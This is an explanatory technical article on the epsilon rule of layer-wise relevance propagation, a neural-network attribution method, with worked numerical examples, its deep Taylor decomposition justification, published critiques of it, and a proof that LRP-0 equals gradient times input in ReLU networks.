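# The epsilon rule in layer-wise relevance propagation and its stabilizer term

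## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network. It divides the score that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "rooster" on one photograph, among the features of that input, here the pixels. Each pixel gets a number, its relevance, and the numbers add up at least roughly to the score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for neural networks and kernel classifiers. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a page by Fraunhofer HHI, one of the groups that developed the method, LRP now also covers recurrent networks, one-class support vector machines and k-means clustering.

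LRP comes in several versions, which differ in how they divide up relevance at each layer. One version, the epsilon rule, differs from the basic rule, LRP-0, only by a small constant in a denominator, so understanding LRP-0 is enough to understand most of the epsilon rule.

### The network and its score

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers of simple units, called neurons, in which numbers pass only from the input towards the output. Every neuron holds a number, its activation. In the lowest layer the activations are the input features themselves, such as the brightness of each pixel. To compute a neuron j in the next layer up, the network multiplies the activation a_i of each neuron i below it by a weight w_ij, a number that training has fixed. The product is the contribution of i to j:

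z_ij = a_i · w_ij

The network adds up these contributions, together with a constant that belongs to neuron j, its bias b_j. The total is the pre-activation:

z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j

An activation function then turns z_j into the activation a_j. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a_j = max(0, z_j), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the top layer has one neuron per class, whose value is the score for that class.

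Which inputs produced this score? For a linear classifier, which computes its score as a plain weighted sum of the features, the answer is easy. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, simply read off the terms of the sum, so that the relevance of a feature is its value times its weight. A feature then counts as relevant only if it is present in the input and the classifier reacts to it. They contrast this with sensitivity analysis, which scores a feature by how strongly a small change to it would alter the output. In the linear case that score is the squared weight (or its absolute value), and it comes out the same for every image. On a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis gave high values to parts of the empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would have raised the score. The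 LRP map picked out the scooter. (They made that map with a different LRP rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, but the contrast between the two questions is the same.)

A deep network's output is not a simple sum of contributions from its inputs, because an activation function sits between each layer and the next. Within one neuron, however, the pre-activation is still a sum of input contributions plus a bias. LRP therefore treats each neuron as it would a linear model, working neuron by neuron from the network's output back to its input.

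Researchers usually show the result as a heatmap, an image the same size as the input in which each pixel's colour represents its relevance. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the common colouring, with red for features that increase the target output and blue for features that decrease it. In the rooster example from *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues), the head and the comb receive the most relevance.

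However, a heatmap's colours don't show the absolute size of the relevance values. Before colouring their maps for kernel classifiers, Bach and colleagues divided each pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the image, so the strongest pixel was always 1 or −1. If propagation had halved every pixel's relevance, the heatmap would look exactly the same.

### The backward pass

LRP needs two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the score as usual and stores every activation. The backward pass runs from the output to the input. It starts by assigning the output neuron under study a relevance equal to its own output, and every other output neuron a relevance of zero. Samek and colleagues use the output value before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. They add that it can be useful to start from a class other than the predicted one, such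 as the true class when the prediction is wrong.

Each neuron j that holds relevance R_j now sends a message R_i←j to every neuron i that feeds it. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of the messages that arrive there:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

The same step repeats layer by layer down to the input. Bach and colleagues illustrate it with a network of seven neurons in which the third input feeds hidden neurons 5 and 6. The relevance of that input is the sum of the messages from neurons 5 and 6.

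An LRP pass is fast. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, reports 204 LRP explanations per second on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient over a path of inputs, produced 5.8 per second, and covering up the image patch by patch produced 2.4.

The description so far doesn't determine how large each message should be. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints on the messages rather than by a single formula. The main constraint is conservation, which requires the messages that leave a neuron to add up to the relevance that the neuron holds.

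Σ_i R_i←j = R_j

If this holds at every neuron, the total relevance is the same in every layer, and the pixel relevances sum to the score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compares this principle to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it.

Many different rules can satisfy conservation, and some produce misleading heatmaps. For example, Bach and colleagues give a rule for linear classifiers that splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Suppose there are two terms, +3 and −2, and no bias. The score is 1, and the rule assigns 0.6 to the first feature and 0.4 to the second. These values sum to the score, but both features appear to support the class, even though the second lowered the score. Samek and colleagues remark that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an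 explanation, so there is no agreed standard for choosing among these rules.

### LRP-0

The first rule that Bach and colleagues propose for neural networks gives each lower neuron a share of R_j equal to its share of the pre-activation:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Adding up the messages from all the neurons above gives the rule in its usual form:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

This rule is LRP-0, which some authors call LRP-z. If a neuron without a bias receives contributions of +3 and +2, its pre-activation is 5. If its relevance is 1, the neuron below that contributed 3 gets 3/5 of that relevance, or 0.6, and the one that contributed 2 gets 0.4.

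If the +2 is changed to −1, the pre-activation falls to 2, the shares become 3/2 and −1/2, and the messages are 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. The supporting input receives more than the whole relevance because its contribution of 3 is larger than the pre-activation. A contribution opposite in sign to the pre-activation receives relevance opposite in sign to the neuron's, which Bach and colleagues note as a property of the rule. If the activity of neuron j counts in favour of the class, then an input that reduced this activity counts against the class.

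Once R_j is given, the formula splits it using only the contributions and the pre-activation, so the activation function matters only through the size of R_j. Bach and colleagues consider the ratio of contribution to pre-activation a sensible measure for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, since both functions are monotonic and give zero at zero. With ReLU, a hidden neuron with a negative pre-activation has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the layer above, receives no relevance and has none to pass on.

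A small example network has two inputs, with values 1 and 2, and no biases. Hidden neuron A has weights 3 and 1, so the inputs contribute 3 and 2, and its activation is 5. Hidden neuron B has weights 2 and −0.5, so the inputs contribute 2 and −1, and its activation is 1. The output neuron subtracts B's activation from A's, which gives a score of 4.

In the backward pass, A gets a relevance of 5 and B gets −1, because B lowered the score. A passes 3 to the first input and 2 to the second. The inputs' shares at B are 2/1 and −1/1, and multiplying them by B's relevance of −1 gives messages of −2 and +1. The second input's message is positive because that input reduced the activation of B, which counted against the class. The first input ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 and the second with 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of 4.

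Gradient times input, an attribution method that multiplies each input feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it, also gives 1 and 3 here. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed in *Not Just A Black Box* that the two methods agree for ReLU networks in general.

### The share of the bias

Real networks usually have biases, which do not belong to any input feature. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* treats a bias as the weight of an extra neuron in the lower layer whose activation is always 1. This neuron receives a share of relevance like any other, but it has no neurons below it to pass that share to.

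Return to the contributions of +3 and +2 and add a bias of +1. The pre-activation is 6, the two lower neurons get 0.5 and 0.33, and the remaining 0.17 stays with the bias. With a bias of −1 the pre-activation is 4, and the lower neurons get 0.75 and 0.5. That makes 1.25, which is more than the neuron held. Bach and colleagues give the general formula:

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − b_j / z_j)

The bias absorbs relevance when it has the same sign as the pre-activation and adds relevance when the signs differ. This can happen in every layer, so the sum of the pixel relevances usually only approximates the score.

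*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which extends LRP to models that compare two inputs, notes that exact conservation requires a rule that loses no relevance, such as LRP-0, and a network whose biases contribute nothing, for example because they stayed at zero in training. For a network that already has biases, Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the leftover relevance over the neurons in the layer below.

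Another option is to leave the bias out of the denominator. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) defines LRP-0 this way, dividing by only the sum of the contributions, so the shares always add up to one. In Bach and colleagues' rule, the denominator z_j includes the bias, and their epsilon rule keeps it there. The two papers' formulas look nearly identical, so this difference is easy to miss when comparing implementations.

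### Small pre-activations

Conservation fixes the sum of the messages but doesn't limit their size. Suppose a neuron without a bias receives contributions of +3 and −2.99. Its pre-activation z_j is 0.01, so if it holds a relevance of 1, one neuron below gets 300 and the other gets −299. These messages still sum to 1, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem. The messages grow as the two contributions come closer to cancelling, and the formula is undefined when the pre-activation is exactly zero. Bach and colleagues say the drawback of the rule is that messages can become unbounded when z_j is small.

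The harm this does depends on the activation function, because R_j depends on z_j. Every message that reaches a hidden neuron j from above contains its activation a_j as a factor, and for an active ReLU a_j equals z_j. A neuron with a tiny pre-activation therefore tends to hold little relevance, and the factor a_j cancels the tiny denominator. Ancona and colleagues show that for ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio of activation to pre-activation stays bounded as the pre-activation approaches zero, even without a stabilizing constant. For the sigmoid and softplus functions, which are clearly positive at a pre-activation of zero, the ratio can become extremely large. In their experiments with those functions, the attributions were not meaningful and were concentrated on a few features, and they suspect this ratio is the reason.

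With ReLU, the messages stay finite, but they can still be much larger in magnitude than the relevance they divide. If the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 feeds the output through a weight of 1, it has a relevance of 0.01 but sends +3 and −2.99 to the layer below. To reduce this problem, Bach and colleagues propose what is now known as the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator when z_j is positive or zero and subtracts it when z_j is negative.

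## What does the stabilizer do to weak and contradictory contributions?

The epsilon rule, or LRP-ε, keeps the LRP-0 message and changes only its denominator. Bach and colleagues define it for a constant ε ≥ 0 in two cases:

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε) · R_j, if z_j ≥ 0

R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j − ε) · R_j, if z_j < 0

Both cases push the denominator further from zero, on the side where it already lies. If sign(z_j) stands for −1 when z_j is negative and +1 otherwise, one formula covers both:

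R_i←j = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

The added term ε · sign(z_j) is the stabilizer. (At z_j = 0 the sign has to count as +1, which anyone coding the rule needs to watch, since many library functions return 0 there.)

The denominator is now at least ε in absolute value, so no message can exceed |z_ij| · |R_j| / ε. Under LRP-0, the neuron with contributions of +3 and −2.99 and a relevance of 1 sent messages of 300 and −299. With ε = 0.1, its denominator is 0.11 and it sends about 27.3 and −27.2.

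### What the stabilizer absorbs

Those two messages add up to only 0.09, although the neuron held a relevance of 1. The remaining 0.91 never reaches the layer below. For the general case, Bach and colleagues give the sum of the messages as:

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε)), if z_j ≥ 0

Σ_i R_i←j = R_j · (1 − (b_j − ε) / (z_j − ε)), if z_j < 0

The fraction in each line is the share of R_j that does not reach the lower neurons. For a positive pre-activation, this share splits into b_j / (z_j + ε), which goes to the bias, and ε / (z_j + ε), which goes to the stabilizer.

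With contributions of +3 and +2, a bias of +1, a relevance R_j of 1 and ε = 1, the denominator is 7. The lower neurons get 0.43 and 0.29, and the bias and the stabilizer absorb 0.14 each. If the bias is −1 instead, the denominator is 5 and the lower neurons get 0.6 and 0.4. These messages sum to exactly 1 because the bias adds 0.2 and the stabilizer removes 0.2. The messages can therefore sum to R_j even when the stabilizer has an effect.

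Unlike a bias, the stabilizer can only remove relevance, because its share, ε / (|z_j| + ε), always lies between 0 and 1 when ε is positive. Bach and colleagues note that it removes all the relevance as ε becomes very large.

### One factor for the whole neuron

The size of the denominator has grown from |z_j| to |z_j| + ε, and its sign is the same as before. The epsilon rule is therefore LRP-0 multiplied by a single factor:

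R_i←j = |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε) · (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

The retention factor, |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), is the fraction of neuron j's relevance that remains after the stabilizer is applied. It depends only on the size of the pre-activation relative to ε. A neuron retains 91% of its relevance when its pre-activation is ten times ε, half when the two are equal, and 9% when its pre-activation is a tenth of ε. The fraction falls smoothly as the pre-activation shrinks, with no threshold below which a neuron loses all its relevance.

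The retention factor does not depend on the index i, so all the messages that neuron j sends down shrink by the same percentage. If one input received three times as much relevance as another under LRP-0, it still does. A negative message stays negative and keeps its size relative to the positive ones. The stabilizer therefore cannot filter out a small contribution to a strongly activated neuron. If the neuron's pre-activation is 5, a contribution of 0.001 loses the same percentage as a contribution of 3.

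The proportions among the lower neurons can still change, because each one adds up messages from several upper neurons with different retention factors. In the earlier example network, the two hidden neurons had activations of 5 and 1 and relevances of 5 and −1, and LRP-0 gave the two inputs relevances of 1 and 3. If the epsilon rule with ε = 1 replaces LRP-0 in the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs, the stronger hidden neuron retains 5/6 of its relevance and the weaker one retains half.

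Without the stabilizer, the first input gets +3 from the stronger neuron and −2 from the weaker one, for a relevance of 1. With the stabilizer, it gets +2.5 and −1, so its relevance rises to 1.5. The second input's messages drop from +2 and +1 to about +1.67 and +0.5, so its relevance falls from 3 to 2.17. Every message shrinks in magnitude, but the first input gains relevance because its negative message shrinks most.

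### Three neurons compared

Three neurons without biases, each with a relevance of 1, show how the rule treats weak and contradictory contributions. Neuron A receives contributions of +3 and +2, which are large and have the same sign. Neuron B receives +4 and −3.9, which are large but nearly cancel. Neuron C receives +0.06 and +0.04, which have the same sign but are tiny. The pre-activation is 5 for A and 0.1 for both B and C. The table gives the two messages that each neuron sends.

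| Neuron | Contributions | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.59, 0.39 | 0.50, 0.33 |
| B | +4, −3.9 | 40, −39 | 20, −19.5 | 3.64, −3.55 |
| C | +0.06, +0.04 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.055, 0.036 |

Without a stabilizer, A and C send identical messages because LRP-0 depends only on proportions. At ε = 0.1, A retains 98% of its relevance, while B and C each retain 50%. At ε = 1, A retains 83%, while B and C each retain 9%. B and C are damped equally at every ε because they have the same pre-activation, so B's first message is about 67 times as large as C's at both ε = 0 and ε = 1.

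B's messages also remain larger than A's, and raising ε further would not reverse this. For a very large ε, the pre-activation hardly matters in the denominator, and every message approaches z_ij · R_j / ε. With equal relevance, the neuron with the largest contributions then sends the largest messages, and B's contribution of 4 exceeds A's of 3. B's net output does become small, since its two messages add up to 0.09 at ε = 1, while A's add up to 0.83.

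Giving all three neurons the same relevance isolates the stabilizer's effect, but it makes B look worse than it would in a ReLU network. In such a network, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor c_j from the layers above, and each message is z_ij · c_j times the retention factor. If c_j is 1 for all three neurons, A has a relevance of 5, and B and C have 0.1 each.

Under LRP-0, B then sends +4 and −3.9, while A sends +3 and +2. At ε = 0.1, the order has already changed: B sends +2 and −1.95, while A sends +2.94 and +1.96. At ε = 1, B sends only +0.36 and −0.35, while A sends +2.5 and +1.67. With ReLU, then, a moderate ε does make the relevance sent by a neuron with nearly cancelling inputs small compared with that sent by other neurons. Neurons with a sigmoid or softplus activation function give results closer to those in the table.

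### "Weak or contradictory"

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) use the epsilon rule for every weighted sum in LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sequence step by step and store information in memory cells. They write that the stabilizer absorbs some relevance "when the weighted activations are weak or contradictory". This description is common, and Samek and colleagues use the same two adjectives.

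In the example, neuron C's contributions are weak and neuron B's are contradictory. The formula treats the two the same way because it contains the pre-activation, which is 0.1 in both cases, and nothing about how the contributions produced it. The difference matters a good deal for an explanation, because neuron C barely responded to anything, while neuron B had strong evidence for and against, which a user might well want to know about.

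The word "contradictory" also needs qualifying, because contradictory contributions are heavily absorbed only if they cancel to a remainder that is small compared with ε. Suppose a fourth neuron receives +104 and −99. These contributions largely cancel, but the pre-activation is 5, so the neuron has exactly the same retention factor as neuron A. With a relevance of 1 and ε = 1, it sends about +17.3 and −16.5. Samek and colleagues come closer to this condition elsewhere in the same chapter, when they write of neurons with "weak net contributions". They say that the stabilizer drives the relevance of such neurons to zero, which holds for the sum of the messages but less well for the individual messages.

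When a neuron has contributions of +4 and −4, a relevance of 1 and ε = 0.1, the contributions cancel exactly and the stabilizer absorbs all of the neuron's relevance. The neuron still sends +40 and −40 to the layer below. These messages may cancel if they reach the same pixels by different routes. Otherwise they leave a strong positive spot and a strong negative one in the final map. This does not happen in a ReLU network, because a neuron with a pre-activation of zero holds no relevance.

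An LSTM uses the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid instead of ReLU. Because the sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, a sigmoid gate could hold a lot of relevance even when its pre-activation is tiny. Arras and colleagues avoid this with a propagation rule for places where the network multiplies a signal by a gate. The rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the ground that gates exist to control the flow of information. The epsilon rule then divides up only the signal's relevance. The signal passes through a hyperbolic tangent, which is zero at zero, so a tiny pre-activation produces a signal close to zero, which usually has little relevance for the stabilizer to absorb.

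### The loss of conservation

The epsilon rule breaks conservation at every neuron that holds relevance, apart from coincidences such as the bias of −1 above. For their main experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues computed the maps with LRP-0, which has no stabilizer, because the stabilizer "causes relevance to leak from one layer to another". They add that this happens especially when one measures a digit's relevance for a class other than its own.

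The experiments were designed to compare relevance maps for different classes. They used networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each, and coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as +1 so that an empty area could count as evidence as much as a stroke. The blank area at the open top of a handwritten 4 received strong positive relevance in the map for the class "4" and negative relevance in the map for the class "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there. The results include side-by-side maps of all ten classes for 16 randomly selected digits.

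The paper doesn't explain why the leak is worse for another class than for the winning one. One likely reason is that a wrong class's score can be a small difference between large amounts of evidence for and against it. If that score is 0.1 and ε is 1, the output neuron passes on only 9% of its relevance, compared with 91% for a winning class with a score of 10. The retention factors of the hidden neurons don't depend on the class, because the forward pass fixes their pre-activations before anyone chooses a class to explain. The class affects only how much relevance each hidden neuron receives, so a class that places more of its relevance on weakly activated neurons will lose more of it.

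Subtracting the sum of the pixel relevances from the score can understate how much relevance the stabilizer absorbs, even in a network without biases. The stabilizer shrinks negative relevance as well as positive relevance, and shrinking negative relevance raises the total. In the example network with ε = 1, the stronger hidden neuron's relevance falls by 0.83, from 5 to 4.17, while the weaker one's rises by 0.5, from −1 to −0.5. The total therefore falls by only 0.33, from 4 to 3.67.

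The total relevance can even rise. Suppose the output neuron subtracts three times the weaker neuron's activation, so the score is 2 and the relevances are 5 and −3. The hidden neurons then pass on 4.17 and −1.5, so the inputs receive a total of 2.67, which is more than the score they are supposed to divide up.

For a neuron without a bias, scaling the messages up until they add up to R_j again undoes the stabilizer, because dividing them by the retention factor gives LRP-0. The epsilon rule's only effect on such a neuron is therefore absorption, and one cannot have the damping without the loss. One can instead scale all the pixel relevances by a common number so that they add up to the score, but this doesn't change a heatmap that is already divided by its largest value. Bach and colleagues also propose the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately and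 loses no relevance to a stabilizer.

Other authors count the loss as a benefit. According to Samek and colleagues, some LRP rules, including the epsilon rule, lose relevance by design to improve the signal-to-noise ratio of the explanation. Arras and colleagues state that a large ε tends to keep only the most salient factors. On this view, the absorbed relevance is mostly noise, and a map is better without it. The losses also compound from layer to layer, so the view matters more in deeper networks. Accepting it requires some reason to think that the relevance a neuron loses is the part that should be removed.

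### Absorption as a Taylor expansion

The main theoretical argument for the rule comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules from Taylor expansions. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function's value at one point as its value at a reference point plus a term for each input. Each term multiplies the change in that input by the function's slope with respect to that input at the reference point. If the function is linear between the two points, the approximation is exact, and each term is that input's contribution to the difference between the two values.

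Applying this to a whole network at once works badly. Samek and colleagues list several difficulties, among them that good reference points are hard to find and that the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands the relevance of one neuron at a time, as a function of the activations in the layer directly below. It assumes that this function has a simple form. For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the form is:

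R_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i · w_ij) · c_j

The factor c_j represents everything that happens in the higher layers, and the framework treats it as a constant. As long as the neuron is active, the function is linear, so the expansion has no remainder.

Now choose a reference point at which every lower activation has shrunk to the same fraction δ of its actual value, so that a_i becomes δ · a_i. The pre-activation shrinks by the same fraction, and so does the neuron's relevance:

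relevance at the reference point = δ · z_j · c_j = δ · R_j

The term for lower neuron i is the change in its activation times the slope:

(a_i − δ · a_i) · w_ij · c_j = (1 − δ) · (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

This is the LRP-0 message multiplied by 1 − δ. If δ = ε / (z_j + ε), then 1 − δ = z_j / (z_j + ε), which is the retention factor of an active neuron, and the term for i becomes the epsilon rule's message. The absorbed relevance is δ · R_j, the value of the function at the reference point. In this reading, the stabilizer leaves this relevance unexplained rather than destroying it, because the expansion covers only the difference between the actual activations and a weaker version of them that would already have had relevance δ · R_j.

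For neuron A and ε = 1, δ is 1/6. The expansion compares the actual activations with activations one sixth as large and distributes 83% of the relevance. For neurons B and C, δ is about 0.91, so the reference activations are about 91% as large as the actual ones and the expansion distributes only about 9% of the relevance. LRP-0 is the limit as δ goes to zero and the reference point moves to the origin.

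Samek and colleagues use the reference point to explain why LRP-0 gives noisy maps in deep networks. Its reference is the origin, which is far from the actual data point, and a distant reference is likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. Under the epsilon rule the reference lies closer, which they say puts the explanation in a better context. Within one neuron, however, a closer reference doesn't change the inputs' relative contributions, because all the points on the line from the origin to the actual activations give the same proportions and differ only in scale. The argument therefore has to be about how the contributions of several neurons combine, where a neuron with a close reference point counts for less.

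When the neuron has a bias, the same δ still produces the messages of the epsilon rule, and the value at the reference point becomes R_j · (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε), which matches the loss in the conservation formula. But the derivation holds only if the neuron is active at the reference point, because the slope there is otherwise zero. This requires b_j + ε to be positive, or zero in the limiting case, so a neuron with a bias of −1 needs an ε of at least 1.

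When ε is exactly 1, the reference point of the neuron with contributions of +3 and +2 and a bias of −1 lies at one fifth of its activations. The contributions there are 0.6 and 0.4. The bias cancels them, so the relevance is zero. This is why the neuron's messages added up to 1. With a much smaller ε, the reference point lies on the inactive side, where the derivation no longer applies.

Treating c_j as constant is also an approximation. Samek and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for LRP-0 and LRP-ε because two nested sums dilute any dependence on the activations. Under LRP-0 in a ReLU network, c_j stays constant as long as no neuron switches on or off. Under the epsilon rule, c_j contains the retention factors of the layers above, which vary with the activations. If a pre-activation rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at ε = 1, the retention factor rises from 0.09 to 0.17, while a rise from 5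 to 5.1 hardly changes it. The approximation is therefore worst for weakly activated neurons, which the stabilizer also affects most.

### Objections to the deep Taylor reading

The most detailed criticism of the framework is Sixt and Landgraf's *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022). It mentions the epsilon rule only briefly, as an extension of LRP-0 for numerical stability, but its arguments are relevant to any rule based on deep Taylor decomposition.

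A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its input space divides into regions within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is reliable only if its reference point lies in the same region as the actual input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area where the reference point may lie, and they observe that the usual methods have no step to keep reference points inside it.

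To test this, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons, gave it random weights and non-positive biases, and computed the reference points for 1,000 random inputs. They compared the gradient at each reference point with the gradient at the input. For all four rules tested, including LRP-0, some of the reference points lay in a different region from the input. Some produced the same network output as the input, so they cannot be used to explain that output. They consider a tiny, untrained network sufficient because one counterexample refutes a general claim, but the experiment does not estimate how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

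They did not test the epsilon rule, whose reference points stay in the right linear region at every layer if the network has no biases. According to *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number t also multiplies the output by t, and each linear region extends to the origin. An input that shrinks towards the origin therefore stays in its region, and the epsilon rule's reference points are copies of the actual activations shrunk in this way.

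Biases remove this guarantee, and Sixt and Landgraf used biases in their test. They give an example in which every neuron of a layer has a bias of −1. At the origin all these neurons are inactive and the gradient is zero, so the origin cannot serve as a reference point for an input that activates them. The condition that ε be at least as large as the magnitude of a negative bias reflects the same problem for a single neuron. Meeting this condition at one neuron does not ensure that the neurons in later layers stay in their region.

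A deeper objection, from Sixt and Landgraf, is that the theory doesn't specify the reference points. If these stay fixed while the activations vary slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure reduces to the gradient of the output times the distance between the input and its reference point. With the reference at zero, this is gradient times input, and the derivation has added nothing. If the reference points move with the activations, their movement affects the result, and a suitable choice of movement can produce any explanation at all. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

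LRP-0 has a fixed reference point at the origin. The epsilon rule's reference point moves because it is a fraction of the current activations, and that fraction depends on the pre-activation. Applying the layer-by-layer expansion literally would require including this movement in the slopes, but the epsilon rule leaves it out by treating c_j as a constant. Sixt and Landgraf accept that such a constant can be correct locally if the reference point stays in the same linear region, but rule out a constant that holds for all inputs. For the epsilon rule, even the local version is only approximate because the retention factors vary.

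The practical importance of this lack of constraint came up in a dispute over another LRP rule, a version of alpha-beta that passes on only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that the maps of certain LRP rules hardly depend on the network's deeper layers. Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) then tested explanation methods in *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark of questions about images of simple objects, where the correct location of the evidence is known. The positive-only rule did well at highlighting the object each question was about. Arras, Osman and Samek suggested that the problem Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found might become dominant only in networks with very many layers.

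Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with a network that reached 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The maps looked the same when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one, but changed when the question changed. They attribute this to the network feeding the question into its middle layers, so that the activations there already favour the object the question is about. The rule could highlight the right object without reflecting how the final layers chose the answer.

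This result does not transfer directly to the epsilon rule, which keeps negative contributions. The insensitivity arises because the positive-only rule multiplies matrices without negative entries, and products of such matrices quickly lose almost all information about where the calculation started. The dispute does affect how much support the epsilon rule can draw from deep Taylor decomposition, because that framework also supplies a derivation for the positive-only rule, and that rule still ignores part of the network.

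Samek and colleagues think that the LRP rules no longer look like heuristics once each has a reference point, and that one can design new rules by asking which reference points suit a layer. They point out that when the activations come from ReLU, the reference points of LRP-0 and the epsilon rule have no negative components, so the layer could receive them as inputs. This requirement excludes some reference points but does not single out the epsilon rule, because every δ between 0 and 1 meets it.

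As δ approaches 1, the reference point moves closer to the actual activations, but less relevance remains to distribute. At δ = 1, the reference point is as close as possible and no relevance is left, so closeness to the data cannot determine δ either. Choosing δ requires a compromise between closeness and remaining relevance, and the framework contains no rule for finding it.

The expansion does not even require that weak neurons lose more relevance than strong ones. For a network without biases, the same derivation works if one sets δ to z_j / (z_j + ε) instead of ε / (z_j + ε). At ε = 1, neuron A would then pass on only 17% of its relevance, and neurons B and C would pass on 91%. People prefer the epsilon rule to this one because they believe that neurons with small pre-activations carry more noise than information. That is a claim about trained networks, and it does not follow from the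 expansion.

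## Why does epsilon at zero give gradient times input?

When ε is zero, the epsilon rule becomes LRP-0. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces the same map as gradient times input, which involves no division. The proof of this equivalence also shows which small denominators are dangerous and where the noise in LRP-0 maps comes from.

The gradient of a score S is the list of its derivatives with respect to the input features. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed.

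### The proof

Write the relevance of every neuron as its activation times a factor:

R_j = a_j · c_j

The claim is that c_j is the derivative of the score with respect to a_j. This holds at the output neuron. Its relevance and activation both equal the score, so its factor c_j is 1, which is also the derivative of the score with respect to itself.

Now suppose the claim holds for every neuron j in some layer. Inserting R_j = a_j · c_j into LRP-0, with the contribution z_ij written out as a_i · w_ij, gives:

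R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · c_j

Every term contains a_i, so it can move in front of the sum:

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

The relevance of the lower neuron is again its activation times a factor:

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · (a_j / z_j) · c_j

If neuron j is an active ReLU, a_j equals z_j and the ratio a_j / z_j is 1. If it is inactive, a_j is zero and so is the ratio. These are also the slopes of the ReLU function, which rises with slope 1 above zero and is flat below. The ratio is therefore the derivative of ReLU at z_j:

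c_i = Σ_j w_ij · ReLU′(z_j) · c_j

This is the chain rule of calculus. A small change in a_i changes z_j by w_ij times as much, which changes a_j by a further factor of ReLU′(z_j) and the score by a further factor of c_j. Adding up the effects through all the upper neurons gives the derivative of the score with respect to a_i, so the claim holds one layer further down. Repeating the step down to the input, where the activations are the features x_i, gives:

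R_i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

At a pre-activation of exactly zero, the ratio is 0/0 and ReLU has no derivative. Setting the ratio and the derivative to zero in this case keeps the two methods in agreement.

### A check with biases

In the earlier example network, with input values of 1 and 2 and no biases, both methods gave relevances of 1 and 3. Adding a bias of −1 to hidden neuron A lowers its pre-activation from 5 to 4, and adding a bias of +1 to hidden neuron B raises its pre-activation from 1 to 2. The input contributions are still 3 and 2 for A, and 2 and −1 for B. The output neuron subtracts B from A, so the score is now 2.

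Under LRP-0, A has a relevance of 4 and B has −2. A sends 3/4 · 4 = 3 to the first input and 2/4 · 4 = 2 to the second. B sends 2/2 · (−2) = −2 to the first input and −1/2 · (−2) = 1 to the second. The total relevance is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second.

We can compute the gradient from the weights. The first input reaches the score through A with a weight of 3 and through B with a weight of 2, which the output neuron subtracts, so the derivative is 3 − 2 = 1. For the second input, it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying these derivatives by the input values of 1 and 2 gives 1 and 3 again.

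The biases changed the score from 4 to 2 but did not change the map. A bias changes the activation and the pre-activation of an active neuron by the same amount, so their ratio stays at 1. A bias can affect the map only by switching neurons on or off. The two relevances in the map still add up to 4, and the biases receive the remaining −2, or −1 each.

### What the equivalence requires

Shrikumar and colleagues reached the result by following relevance through two successive layers. The middle layer's activation appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. Only the top neuron's activation remains in a denominator, and it cancels too if that neuron's relevance equals its activation. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, by Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), gives an induction proof like the one above in its appendix. The proof also covers max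 pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest of several activations. Both methods send all the relevance through this layer to the neuron that supplied the largest value.

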